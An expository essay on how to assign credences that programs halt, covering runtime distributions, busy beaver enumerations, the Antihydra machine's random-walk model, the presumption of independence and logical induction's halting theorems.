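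Calude and Dumitrescu use an assumed distribution of halting times to build an anytime algorithm, which can be interrupted at any moment and gives better answers the longer it runs. It runs a program until a fraction 1 − 1/M of halting programs should have halted, and if the program is still running, declares that it never halts. If the distribution is right, the algorithm wrongly declares this for at most one in M halting programs.

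More than one in M of the algorithm's "never halts" verdicts can be wrong, because that share depends as much on the base rate of halting as on the runtimes. Suppose M is 100 and 9,900 of 10,000 programs halt. The algorithm may then give up on 99 programs that would have halted, along with the 100 that never do, so almost half of these verdicts would be wrong. If only 5,000 of the programs halted, about 1 percent of the verdicts would be wrong.

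Calude and Dumitrescu also suggest testing the assumed distribution by running many programs in parallel, recording when each one halts, and comparing these times with the distribution using a standard statistical test. This is a good way to catch a distribution like 1/2^t, which real runtimes would quickly show to be wrong. But the sample contains only programs that halted before the experiment ended, so it provides no direct evidence about later times.

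Another argument tries to avoid assuming a distribution of runtimes. If an N-bit program halts after t steps, we can describe t in about N bits, as the runtime of that program. If t is much larger than 2^N, most numbers of that size have no description that short. Calude and Desfontaines (2014), in *Anytime Algorithms for Non-Ending Computations*, use this to show that such late halting times are rare among all numbers. They infer that a program still running after a certain computable time probably never halts.

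The inference is a poor guide to credence. A program that counts to 10^100 and then stops certainly halts, but because it halts at a single moment, almost no late moment is its halting time, just as with a program that never halts. The waiting times are also too long to be practical, as Calude and Stay acknowledge. In their version, a 3,484-bit program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture would have to run for at least 2^6,969 steps before the argument applied.

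### Why no computable distribution fits the longest runs

Busy beaver runtimes grow faster than any computable function, so any computable distribution must eventually underestimate how often programs halt very late. Bienvenu and colleagues work out by how much. Here BB(n) means the longest runtime of any halting program of up to n bits. Their programs take no input and run on an *optimal machine*, an interpreter for a language that is about as concise as possible. The shortest program for any output is at most a constant number of bits longer in this language than in any other.

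Let H again be the number of programs of up to n bits that halt. H cannot be described in much fewer than n bits. Someone who knew H could run all these programs until H of them had halted, list their outputs, and pick the first string not on the list. If H had a description much shorter than n bits, some program of up to n bits could use it to find and output this string. The string would then be on the list, which is a contradiction.

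Suppose that by time t, all but 2^(n − k) of the halting programs have halted. We could find H by counting the programs that have halted by time t and adding the number that will halt later, which takes only about n − k bits to write down. Since describing H takes about n bits, a description of t must contain the other k or so. The same is true of every number larger than t, because at most 2^(n − k) programs halt after it. So t must be larger than any number with a description much shorter than k bits, and the largest such number is about BB(k).

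To reduce the share of programs that are still running but will eventually halt to about 2^−k, we have to wait roughly BB(k) steps. For instance, Bienvenu and colleagues show that if every program of up to n bits runs for BB(n/2) steps, about 2^(n/2) of those still running will halt later.

If we use an assumed distribution of runtimes to compute a time T after which at most 2^−k of all programs should halt, T will be much too short when k is large. T can be described by a fixed program for the calculation plus k, which takes only about log k bits. So from some k on, far more than 2^−k of all programs halt after T. For someone who knew the true distribution of runtimes, the credence that a program will halt would still approach 0 as it kept running, but more slowly than any computable function that approaches 0.

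The theorem doesn't establish how large k has to be before a given distribution fails. A distribution that fits observed runtimes may well be good enough to distinguish a credence of 0.1 from one of 0.01. But it is a poor basis for a credence of 2^−100, because no experiment could have tested it at probabilities that small.

### Errors that never become rare

The same counting argument limits every method of predicting halting, including those that look at the code. Suppose a method is wrong or gives no answer on at most a fraction 2^−d of all programs of up to n bits. The number of times it answers "halts" then gives H, the number of these programs that halt, to within about 2^(n − d), and we can write down the correction in about n − d bits. Since H needs about n bits, d can't be large. So each method has some positive error rate that it never gets below once n is large enough. Bienvenu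 and colleagues show that letting the method toss coins doesn't help.

In some programming languages, better methods cannot keep reducing these error rates toward zero, because there is a single positive rate that every method reaches or exceeds at infinitely many program sizes. Köhler, Schindelhauer and Ziegler prove this in *On Approximating Real-World Halting Problems* for languages in which every program has enough equivalent copies to make up a fixed share of all long programs. Bienvenu and colleagues prove the same for optimal machines, and Valmari for C++ programs without comments, paired with input files.

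For any error rate above 0, some method achieves it at infinitely many program sizes. For an error of at most 1 percent, consider 101 methods, one for each whole percentage from 0 to 100. Each runs all programs of a given size until its percentage of them has halted, then answers "never halts" for the rest. At every size, the method whose percentage is the true percentage that halt, rounded down, is wrong about less than 1 percent of the programs. Since there are only 101 methods, at least one of them must succeed in this way at infinitely many sizes. But nobody can always tell at which sizes it succeeds.

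If we knew that the base rate of halting for programs of a given size was 60 percent, give or take 1, we could run them all until 59 percent had halted, and at most another 2 percent would ever halt. Knowing the base rate accurately for every size would therefore be almost as good as predicting halting, and it is impossible to compute for the same reason. On an optimal machine, the base rate doesn't approach a limit as programs get longer. Any computable rule for estimating it from program size is off by at least some fixed amount at all large sizes.

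The theorems rule out an error rate that goes to 0, but they allow a predictor that almost never makes a mistake. One source of unavoidable errors is the program D, which does the opposite of what the predictor inside it predicts, together with D's longer copies. In BF, a tiny language with eight one-character commands, Köhler and colleagues make such copies by putting a loop that never runs in front of a program. This guarantees that the copies of a program with m characters make up at least 8^−(m + 2) of all much longer BF programs. For a version of D with 100 characters, that guaranteed share is less than 10^−92.

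### Which programs to count

Base rates also depend on details unrelated to how hard programs are to predict. Two of BF's eight commands are brackets, which must match, and Köhler and colleagues show that the share of n-character strings with matching brackets shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. If strings with unmatched brackets count as programs that never halt, a syntax checker predicts halting correctly for almost all long strings. Valmari calls this kind of result "an anomaly stealing the result". Another example is an invented version of C++ in which a program halts at once unless the first half of its text is blank. People could still write any program in this language, but almost all programs would halt.

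The choice of input also matters. Suppose a compiler ignores everything after the end of a complete program. Most long files then consist of a short program followed by junk. Valmari shows that a table of answers for short programs is enough to predict, with an error rate as small as we like, whether programs halt on an empty input. If each program gets its own text as input, the table no longer works, because the program's behavior can depend on the junk. Every method's error rate then stays above a fixed level at infinitely many file sizes.

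None of these classes resembles the programs people write. Valmari proves that almost all long C++ programs contain comments, because there are so many ways to fill a comment with arbitrary characters. Random code also tends to halt much less often than code with a purpose. Calude and Stay mention an estimate by Langdon and Poli that, on one machine, about 1/√N of random programs of length N halt. For N = 10,000, that is about 1 percent.

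Listing small machines in order of size gives different numbers again. If a Turing machine has only one state and a two-way tape, the first table entry it uses determines whether it halts. That entry either sends the machine to the halting state or keeps the head moving in the same direction forever, reading blank squares. Half of these machines therefore halt. If the tape has a left end, half of all one-state machines fall off it at once and only a quarter reach the halting state.

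For human-written code, one available figure comes from SV-COMP, a yearly competition for program verification tools, where 65.6 percent of the termination tasks in 2025 terminate. The organizers use these tasks to test tools, so the share of programs that run forever is probably higher than in ordinary software.

The choice of class can outweigh what we learn from watching a program run. Suppose 95 percent of the halting programs in a class finish within a minute, and our program is still running after a minute. If 65.6 percent of programs in the class halt, our credence that this one will halt should now be about 9 percent. If only 1 percent halt, it should be about 0.05 percent.

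A narrower class usually fits the program better, but it contains fewer programs whose behavior we know. If the earlier loop, which subtracts 2 until it reaches 0, starts from a random whole number from 1 to 100, the base rate of halting is one half. After 25 rounds without halting, 25 of the 75 remaining starting values lead to halting, so the credence in halting is one third. Among odd starting values the base rate is 0, but anyone who thinks to separate odd from even already understands the loop and doesn't need a base rate.

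The halting rate among all six-state machines is the wrong base rate for Antihydra. Most of those machines are easy to settle, and Antihydra attracted attention because it is hard. It belongs with the machines that nobody has been able to settle, and nobody knows how many of those halt. A credence about Antihydra therefore has to come mainly from how that machine works.

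## Judging one program by proof and by a random model

People who study the smallest Turing machines judge a single machine like Antihydra in stages. They first run it for as long as is practical. If it hasn't halted, they try automatic provers that check for common reasons why a machine never stops. If those fail too, they look for a short rule that sums up many steps at once. They model the remaining behavior as random only if they can't prove where the rule leads.

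They aim to find values of BB(n), here again the most steps that any n-state Turing machine takes before halting when started on a blank tape. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. To find BB(n), they must determine whether each n-state machine halts, except for machines that obviously behave like another one.

### All the machines with five states

In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. A year later Allen Brady, who had proved the maximum number of steps for four states, predicted that nobody would ever prove that no halting five-state machine runs longer. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof that none does, produced by an online collaboration, most of whose members have no academic affiliation.

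There are about 16.7 trillion ways to fill in a five-state table, if some entries may stay blank and a blank entry means "halt". The proof avoids most of them by starting with an empty table. Whenever a machine needs a missing entry, the enumeration makes one copy for each way of filling it in, and skips copies that differ only in the names of their states. That leaves 181,385,789 machines, which the proof settles roughly like this:

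| Method | Never halt | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| Running the machine and looking for loops | 126,994,099 | 48,379,711 |
| Closed sets based on short blocks of tape | 6,005,142 | 0 |
| Other closed sets | 6,617 | 0 |
| Running for up to 47,176,870 steps | 0 | 183 |
| Conversion to a machine already settled | 24 | 0 |
| Individual proofs | 13 | 0 |

A machine is in a loop if it returns to an earlier configuration, or if it keeps repeating the same moves farther along the tape, as the machine that prints 0101 does. A closed set is a set of configurations that includes the starting one, includes no halting one, and has no step leading out of it. For example, if the program that subtracts 2 until it reaches 0 starts from 7, the odd numbers are a closed set. The automatic provers search for closed sets of tape configurations.

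The table also shows how much a credence should change once a machine gets past the first row. Of all the machines on the list, 27 percent halt, but only 183 of the six million that got past the first row do, or about one in 33,000. For a machine picked at random from those six million, a credence of 0.27 that it would halt would have been far too high.

The 13 machines in the last row were much harder. One of them, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps and then enters a loop. The formal proof for another, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines long. An anonymous contributor called mxdys completed the whole proof in 2024 in Coq, a proof checker now called Rocq. Checking it takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. According to BusyBeaverWiki's monthly bulletin, *TMBR* (2026), contributors finished translating the whole proof into Lean, another proof checker, in July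 2026 with help from the AI model Claude.

### The machines with six states

The corresponding list for six states has about 33 billion machines. The number still undecided has fallen quickly:

| Date | Undecided six-state machines |
|---|---|
| May 10, 2023 | 1,458,704 |
| May 27, 2023 | 181,851 |
| May 28, 2024 | 18,560 |
| February 2026 | 1,226 |
| August 31, 2026 | 999 |
| September 30, 2026 | 797 |
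| October 30, 2026 | 608 |

The figures for 2026 count equivalent machines only once. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives 1,303 for October 30 if we count them separately. Contributors have run every undecided machine for at least 10^13 steps.

AI models now do a good deal of this work. In 2025, Blanchard and colleagues reported that AI systems had proved only 58 percent of the first hundred lemmas in the formal proof for four states. In February 2026, Stérin reported in *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had proved 258 of the 260 lemmas in that proof. BusyBeaverWiki attributes much of September's progress on six states to AI solvers.

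A few of the undecided machines turn out to halt. In August and September 2026 the list shrank by 267, and the bulletins for those months report nine machines that contributors found to halt, by simulation or proof (BusyBeaverWiki describes one of the proofs as informal). That is about 3 percent, a rough figure because the bulletins may omit some machines that halted and the remaining machines are probably harder. But it is a better starting credence for an undecided machine than the 27 percent for five-state machines in general.

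Running these machines for longer will not settle whether all of them halt. The longest-running six-state machine known to halt takes more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps. Here 10↑↑k means a tower of k tens, each the exponent of the one below, so 10↑↑3 is already 10 to the power of ten billion. Contributors found rules that skip over enormous numbers of steps, and used them to show that this machine halts.

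Finding such rules has become partly automatic. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that runs a machine, compresses its tape into blocks of repeated symbols, and uses a language model to guess how the block lengths change. The system tests the guesses by further simulation, then writes a proof that Lean can check. It found and proved rules for eleven undecided six-state machines that nobody had analyzed in writing before. A proven rule replaces a question about the tape with one about arithmetic, but it doesn't settle whether the machine halts.

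### Antihydra's rule

Contributors found Antihydra's rule in June 2024, and BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* gives the proof. At certain moments the tape holds a ones, then a single 0, then b ones, with the head just to the right of them and everything else blank. We can write this configuration as (a, b). Antihydra first reaches one of these, (0, 4), after 11 steps, and from then on it follows this rule:

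| b | a | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Even | Any | (a + 2, 3b/2 + 2) |
| Odd | At least 1 | (a − 1, (3b + 3)/2) |
| Odd | 0 | Antihydra halts |

The run begins like this:

| Applications of the rule | a | b | Steps of the machine so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 58 |
| 2 | 4 | 14 | 169 |
| 3 | 6 | 23 | 419 |
| 4 | 5 | 36 | 919 |
| 5 | 7 | 56 | 2,128 |
| 6 | 9 | 86 | 4,841 |

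Each even b adds 2 to a, and each odd b subtracts 1, so Antihydra halts if and only if, at some step, b has been odd more than twice as often as it has been even.

Applying the rule is much faster than running the machine step by step. Each application multiplies b by about 1.5 and replaces about 3b²/4 machine steps, so running Antihydra directly for 10^13 steps covers only 32 applications. Contributors have simulated 2^38 applications, or about 275 billion. By then b has about 48 billion digits, and the number of machine steps has about 97 billion digits.

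A further shortcut let them get that far. Let h be b + 4. The rule then always takes h to 3h/2, rounded down, and h is odd exactly when b is. If h = 2^t u + v, where v is the remainder when h is divided by 2^t, then t applications turn h into 3^t u plus whatever they would turn v into. A program can therefore apply the rule to v, which may be much smaller than h, and add 3^t u at the end. Greg Kuperberg's code does this repeatedly on smaller and smaller pieces, and its running time grows only slightly faster than linearly with the number of applications.

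Nobody knows a shortcut to the answer. The values of h − 1 equal K(3/2)^n rounded down, for a fixed number K, so whether Antihydra halts depends on which of these values are odd. In 1968, Kurt Mahler asked a similar question about the powers of 3/2, and it is still open.

### The chance that Antihydra halts

Suppose b is equally likely to be odd or even at each step, independently of earlier steps. Then a follows a random walk that goes up 2 or down 1 with equal probability, and Antihydra halts if the walk ever reaches −1.

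Let r be the probability that the walk ever gets one level below where it is now. Half the time it does so at once. The other half of the time it first goes up 2, and then has to come down three levels, one after another, which has probability r³. So

r = ½ + ½r³.

This is the same as (r − 1)(r² + r − 1) = 0, whose solutions are 1, (√5 − 1)/2 and a negative number. The walk rises by half a level per step on average, so it can't be certain to come down, which rules out 1. That leaves r = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. To get from n to −1, the walk has to come down n + 1 levels, so the probability that it ever does is

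((√5 − 1)/2)^(n + 1).

| Current value of a | Probability of ever halting |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.09 |

So someone who knew the rule but had seen only the configuration (0, 4), and hadn't checked whether 4 is even, should have thought that Antihydra would probably halt. After two applications of the rule, the probability of halting is 0.09. After 2^38 applications, a is above 2^37, and the formula gives a probability less than 10^−28,723,042,565. The mathematician John Conway called claims like "Antihydra never halts" *probvious*, meaning obvious on probabilistic grounds though nobody has proved them.

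### Doubt about the model

Nobody should have a credence anywhere near 10^−28,723,042,565 that Antihydra halts. That number assumes the parities of b behave like coin flips, and we can't be that sure that they do. Let m be the probability that some unnoticed pattern makes the model badly wrong, and let w be the probability that Antihydra halts if so. The credence should then be

(1 − m) × 10^−28,723,042,565 + m × w.

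With m at 1 in 1,000 and w at 1 in 10, this is 1 in 10,000, and the first term is negligible. Blanchard and colleagues, using a shorter simulation, gave a probability of about 10^−224,394,395. The longer simulation made the exponent 128 times as large, but it should hardly have changed anyone's credence, except by testing the model further.

One good reason to keep m small is that the model is exactly right for a random starting value. If two values of h have the same last t binary digits, their next t parities are the same. If they first differ at the digit worth 2^i, then after i applications one is odd and the other even. So each of the 2^t possible endings gives a different sequence of t parities, and each sequence occurs exactly once. If the last t digits of h were coin flips, the next t parities would be too. The only doubt is whether the starting value 8 is typical.

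The model would also have to be very wrong for Antihydra to have a real chance of halting. If each b were odd with probability 0.6 from now on, the same calculation would give r = 0.82 and a halting probability of about 10^−11,600,000,000. For a real chance, at least about two thirds of the later values of b would have to be odd, over more than a hundred billion applications. The run so far shows no sign of that. After 2^38 applications, a should average 2^37, and its actual value is slightly higher, which is slightly further from halting.

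Researchers can test such models in more detail on other machines. For the six-state machine they call Space Needle, they check whether a fast-growing sequence of whole numbers ever contains a power of 2. In September 2026 a contributor extended the sequence to 100 million terms and found no power of 2. If the terms' last binary digits behaved like coin flips, about three of these terms should be divisible by 2^25 and one or two by 2^26. The highest power of 2 that divided any term was 2^25, which fits the model well.

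But people have proved very little about Antihydra's parities. One result shows that they don't form a Sturmian word, the simplest kind of sequence that never settles into a repeating cycle. That is much weaker than showing that they are evenly mixed. A credence between one in a thousand and one in a million that Antihydra halts seems defensible. Justifying a much smaller one would require a long record of similar arguments that had almost never failed, and nobody has one.

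Doubt about the model matters much less when the model gives a probability far from 0 or 1. BusyBeaverWiki lists a six-state machine with an estimated 2/5 chance of halting and a 3/5 chance of ending up in a loop that moves along the tape. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that this estimate is worthless, the credence in halting should still be 0.40 to two decimal places, however likely halting is in that case. The uncertainty about this machine comes from "coin flips" that nobody has computed yet, whereas nearly all the uncertainty about Antihydra comes from the possibility that its "coin flips" don't behave like coin flips at all.

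### The presumption of independence

The Antihydra model multiplies probabilities as if the parities were independent. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) states the general principle. If we have probabilities for A and for B but know nothing about how A and B are related, we should multiply the two probabilities to get the probability of both, and revise the result if we later notice a connection.

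The main example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes x and x + 2. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x, so the presumption of independence gives a probability of about 1/(ln x)² that both are prime. Adding this up for every x to a million gives about 6,247 pairs. But x being prime affects the chance that x + 2 is prime. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Also, a prime x above 3 leaves remainder 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and if the remainder is 1, x + 2 is divisible by 3. So x + 2 has only a 1/2 chance of not being divisible by 3, compared with 2/3 for an ordinary number.

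| Connections taken into account | Estimated twin prime pairs up to a million |
|---|---|
| None | 6,247 |
| Divisibility by 2 | 12,494 |
| Divisibility by 2 and 3 | 9,370 |
| Divisibility by 2, 3 and 5 | 8,785 |
| Divisibility by every prime | 8,248 |

The true number is 8,169, so the final estimate is off by only 1 percent, and computing that estimate doesn't require counting any twin primes.

The same principle gives a credence that a program will succeed if it tries each 256-bit string until SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data, outputs 256 zeros. If the outputs behave like independent coin flips, each string works with probability 2^−256. With 2^256 strings to try, the probability that at least one works is about 1 − 1/e, or 0.63. This estimate is much more useful than answering "unknown", even though nobody can run the search to the end.

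One objection is that the method can give probability 1 to something false. By the same reasoning as for twin primes, there should be infinitely many pairs x and x + 1 that are both prime. But one of the two is always even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano and colleagues reply that an estimate can be wrong in two ways. There may be more or fewer pairs than expected by chance, which the probability covers, or someone may notice a connection that overturns the whole estimate, which the probability doesn't cover. The reply is fair, but it means that the model's output isn't a credence until one adds the second kind of doubt, as with m above.

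A valid correction can also make an estimate worse. In the table, accounting only for divisibility by 2 moves the estimate from about 1,900 too low to about 4,300 too high. An advocate could exploit this by mentioning only the connections that favor one side. Christiano and colleagues accept that no method can guarantee that every valid argument improves the estimate. The practical remedy is to look for connections in both directions before relying on the number.

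How the principle is applied also matters. If a program is given the same small chance of halting at every step, and the steps are treated as independent, its probability of running forever is 0, so every program would be certain to halt. Christiano and colleagues mention a similar rule, which gives almost every claim of the form "for all x" a probability of 0, as an example of a very bad estimator. Antihydra avoids this problem because its chance of halting shrinks as the value of a grows, which we know only from its rule.

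They want a general algorithm that takes a claim and a set of arguments and returns a best guess. It should follow the basic rules for averages, respect proofs, ignore irrelevant or repeated arguments, and presume independence unless the arguments give a reason not to. They knew of no algorithm that meets all these conditions. So for now, applying the principle takes judgment, and two careful people may build different models of the same program.

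The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested a principle that bears on how likely it is that a connection exists but nobody has noticed it. His no-coincidence principle is that if an outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano, Neyman and Xu wrote their paper, proposed a precise version for circuits that shuffle all strings of 3n bits. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and by chance about 2^n of them should give outputs that also end in n zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, the probability that none did would be about e^(−2^n), which is about 10^−445 for n = 10. The conjecture is that whenever none of these outputs ends in n zeros, there is a short explanation that a fast program could recognize, and that for 99 percent of random circuits the program would accept no explanation.

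If a similar principle held for Turing machines, Antihydra could halt only for a reason, and the failure to find one would count as evidence that it never halts. There are only about 10^17 possible six-state tables, so one of them might do something with odds of one in 10^17 by luck, but that is far too few tables for luck to explain a halt with odds of one in 10^28,723,042,565.

A better objection is that a reason can exist without anyone being able to find it. A cryptographer could hide a trick in a program that looks random, and the conjecture is only that a short explanation exists. Antihydra had no designer to hide a trick, since it was found in a list of all small machines. But people have studied it for only about two and a half years, and failed searches were misleading for the 3SUM problem. The principle therefore justifies making m small, but not negligible.

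### What happened in settled cases

Mathematicians have since settled some questions for which a random model also gives an answer, and the model was right on some and wrong on others. For example, one program searches for positive whole numbers with a³ + b³ = c³ and halts if it finds them. There are about N² ways to choose a and b between N and 2N, and a sum of that size is a cube with a probability proportional to 1/N². The expected number of solutions is therefore about the same, roughly 0.1, each time N doubles. N can double forever, so under the model the program halts with probability 1. But it never halts, as Leonhard Euler showed in the 18th century.

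For fourth and higher powers, the expected number of solutions shrinks fast enough that the total is finite, and small once we've ruled out the first few cases. Eric Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) mentions that Paul Erdős and Stanislaw Ulam argued for Fermat's Last Theorem in a similar way in 1971, more than twenty years before Andrew Wiles proved it. The model gives the right answer for fourth and higher powers but the wrong one for cubes.

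Blanchard and colleagues warn that bad random models can also mislead about Turing machines, giving a halting probability of 1 to machines proved never to halt, and they link to a six-state example. In that case, as with the cubes and the pairs x and x + 1, the model predicted that something would eventually happen because it had infinitely many chances, but a hidden pattern blocked all of them. This is a reason to be more careful with the ten or so entries that BusyBeaverWiki lists as almost certain to halt than with Antihydra. For Antihydra to halt, a hidden pattern would have to bring about something the model makes extremely unlikely.

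Pólya's conjecture shows how misleading a long run without halting can be. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every n from 2 on, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats (12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). A program that checks n = 2, 3, 4 and so on, and stops at the first exception, doesn't halt until n = 906,150,257.

Suppose we replace each number's count with a fair coin flip, even or odd. The lead of even over odd then follows a random walk that is certain to become positive eventually, so the model correctly predicts that the program halts. But under this model, the probability that the program takes as long as it did is only about 1 in 38,000. Someone who had watched the first hundred million values would have had good reason to reject the model, and might well have concluded that the program would run forever.

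They would have been right to reject the model but wrong about the program. The lead of even over odd follows a negative trend of about −0.68√n plus waves of varying lengths, and it becomes positive only when enough waves peak together. A better random model keeps the trend and treats only the timing of the waves as chance, which makes late exceptions unsurprising. In 1958, Brian Haselgrove used the waves to prove that an exception exists, before anyone had found one. For Antihydra too, it is best to work out as much of the structure as possible and leave only the remainder to chance.

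The coin-flip model succeeds on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the primes are distributed. The hypothesis is equivalent to a claim about a running total over the whole numbers with no repeated prime factor. The total goes up by 1 for each number with an even number of prime factors and down by 1 for each with an odd number. The claim is that, for every ε above 0, the total up to n eventually stays below n^(1/2 + ε) in size. A total of coin flips would stay within this bound with probability 1, as Arnaud Denjoy pointed out in 1931. So under the model, a program searching for a counterexample to the hypothesis never halts.

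Coin flips would also take the total past √n itself again and again. Franz Mertens conjectured in 1897 that the actual total never gets that far, and every computed value agrees with him. But in 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved the conjecture false, without finding an explicit exception. A program that searches for one is therefore certain to halt, as the model predicts.

In September 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki, Joseph Shunia published a 120-state Turing machine that halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. At that time, no one could justifiably be more confident about whether the machine halts than about whether the hypothesis is true. Two months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).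 The proof is written in Lean, and after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Anyone who also trusts Shunia's construction can therefore be practically certain that the machine never halts.

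## Logical induction and its guarantees about halting

A person's credences about different programs have to be consistent with each other. Someone who is 70 percent sure that a program halts should be 30 percent sure that it runs forever. If program B halts whenever program A does, they should be at least as sure that B halts as that A does. They should also revise their credences as they work more things out, even without new observations. Building a separate random model for each program, like the one for Antihydra, does not guarantee any of this.

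Under the usual betting argument for the probability rules, a reasoner is irrational if it loses even one bet to someone who has done more calculation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) allows such losses, as long as no bettor with limited computing power can win an unlimited amount at limited risk. The paper lists 17 properties that people have wanted from reasoning under logical uncertainty. Ten of them follow from the only two it builds in: a computer can calculate the credences, and no such bettor can exploit them.

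### Sentences with a daily price

Logical induction starts with a theory such as Peano arithmetic. On each day n = 1, 2, 3, …, a reasoner publishes a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence φ in the theory's language, including every sentence of the form "program p halts on input x". The price is the reasoner's credence in φ. A share of φ pays a dollar if φ is true, and the reasoner must buy or sell any number of shares at the published price.

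Meanwhile, a slow prover works through the theory's theorems. By day n it has proved a finite set of sentences Dₙ, for instance every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. The aim is to price sentences well long before the prover gets to them.

A trader is a program that takes n as input on day n and writes orders, such as "buy 3 shares of φ and sell 2 of ψ". It is efficiently computable if it writes them in a number of steps polynomial in n, so it can run for longer on later days. Its orders can depend on all prices through that day, but only continuously, so a small enough change in a price changes an order only slightly. For example, a trader can't buy a whole share at every price below 50 cents and sell one at every price from 50 cents up, but it can buy less and less as the price rises toward 50 cents.

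Before the prover has settled a sentence, it isn't clear what a share of it is worth. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider every way of making sentences true or false that agrees with Dₙ and with the rules for "and", "or" and "not". They call each one a world. Let W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) be what a trader's cash and shares are worth in world W after n days of trading. The trader exploits the market if the set of values

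{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W agrees with Dₙ }

has a lower limit but no upper limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

For example, suppose the price of "the adding machine halts on 0 + 0" stays at 50 cents forever, even though the prover proves the sentence on day 10, and a trader buys one share every day.

| Day | Shares held | Cash spent | Net worth if the sentence is false | Net worth if it is true |
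|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | $4.50 | −$4.50 | $4.50 |
| 10 | 10 | $5.00 | (ruled out) | $5.00 |
| 100 | 100 | $50.00 | (ruled out) | $50.00 |

The trader never risks more than $4.50, and its winnings grow without limit, so it exploits the market. If the price had instead jumped to $1 on day 11, the trader would have won only $5, which the criterion allows.

Traders can also profit without knowing anything about a program. Suppose the price of "M halts" is 20 cents and the price of "M does not halt" is 30 cents. A trader can buy one share of each for 50 cents, and in every world exactly one of them pays a dollar. This works even if the theory can't settle whether M halts. Each trader can specialize in a single relation between sentences, and together they make the prices consistent with those relations.

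The price of each sentence must also converge. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could gain 20 cents per swing by buying low and selling high. Similar arguments show that the limiting prices P∞(φ) obey the ordinary rules of probability and equal 1 for every theorem. So a logical inductor reaches the logical omniscience that probability theory requires, but only in the limit.

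### How the algorithm finds the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm for one. The main step is to set a day's prices when we already know how the traders will respond to them. Suppose a trader orders 0.7 − p shares of a sentence when its price is p, so it buys below 70 cents and sells above. At 70 cents it orders nothing and can't win anything. If another trader orders 0.4 − p shares, the two orders cancel at 55 cents, where the first trader buys 0.15 shares and the second sells 0.15.

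With many sentences, the algorithm needs prices that work for all of them at once. Suppose a rule raises each sentence's price by the number of shares ordered, or lowers it by the number sold, keeping it between 0 and 1. Because orders change continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the combined order is zero, except perhaps for buying at $1 or selling at $0, and neither can make money. The algorithm searches for fractions close enough to these prices that the combined order on day n can gain at most 2^−n dollars in any world, which adds up to at most $1 over all days.

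There are infinitely many traders, so the algorithm merges them into one. It lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit, which covers every efficiently computable trader, and lets one more trader from the list start trading each day. For trader number k and each positive whole number b, it makes a version of the trader that can never lose more than b dollars and multiplies that version's orders by 2^−(k + b). Together, these scaled versions can lose at most $2.

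If some efficiently computable trader exploited the market, one of its versions would too. The merged trader would get a fixed fraction of that version's unlimited winnings and lose at most $2 on the others, so its winnings would also be unlimited. But the algorithm sets prices so that the merged trader can win at most $1. Therefore, no efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

A trader that has lost most of its budget can place only small orders, so it has little effect on prices. A new trader that finds a pattern in old theorems can change prices without any new observation. Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit raised confidence in his theory in a similar way, but Garrabrant and colleagues see only a weak resemblance, because their algorithm generates new ideas just by going through every possible trader.

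### The halting theorems

The theorems about halting follow from a result called provability induction. Let φ₁, φ₂, … be theorems, and suppose some program can output φₙ in time polynomial in n. Then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1 as n grows. If the theory instead disproves every φₙ, Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 0.

To prove the first part, suppose that for some ε above 0, the price of φₙ on day n is below 1 − ε for infinitely many n. A trader can buy one share at such a price, wait until the prover proves that sentence, and then repeat. It never has more than a dollar at risk and gains at least ε each time, so it exploits the market. The waits may be extremely long, but exploitation has no time limit.

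The sentences only have to be quick to write down. Proving φₙ may take vastly longer than n days, so the delay between accurate prices and proofs can keep growing as n increases.

In the halting theorems, mₙ and qₙ are programs and xₙ and yₙ are their inputs. A program must be able to write them down in time polynomial in n, and the theory must be able to represent computations, as Peano arithmetic can.

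| Theorem | What must hold for every n | Result as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| 4.10.1, halting patterns | mₙ halts on xₙ | Pₙ("mₙ halts on xₙ") → 1 |
| 4.10.2, provable non-halting patterns | The theory proves that qₙ never halts on yₙ | Pₙ("qₙ halts on yₙ") → 0 |
| 4.10.3, not expecting halting | qₙ never halts on yₙ | Pₙ("qₙ halts on yₙ within f(n) steps") → 0, for every computable f |

The proofs are short. If mₙ halts on xₙ, a record of the run proves it, so provability induction applies. Theorem 4.10.2 assumes that the theory disproves each sentence. In Theorem 4.10.3, a record of the first f(n) steps disproves the sentence.

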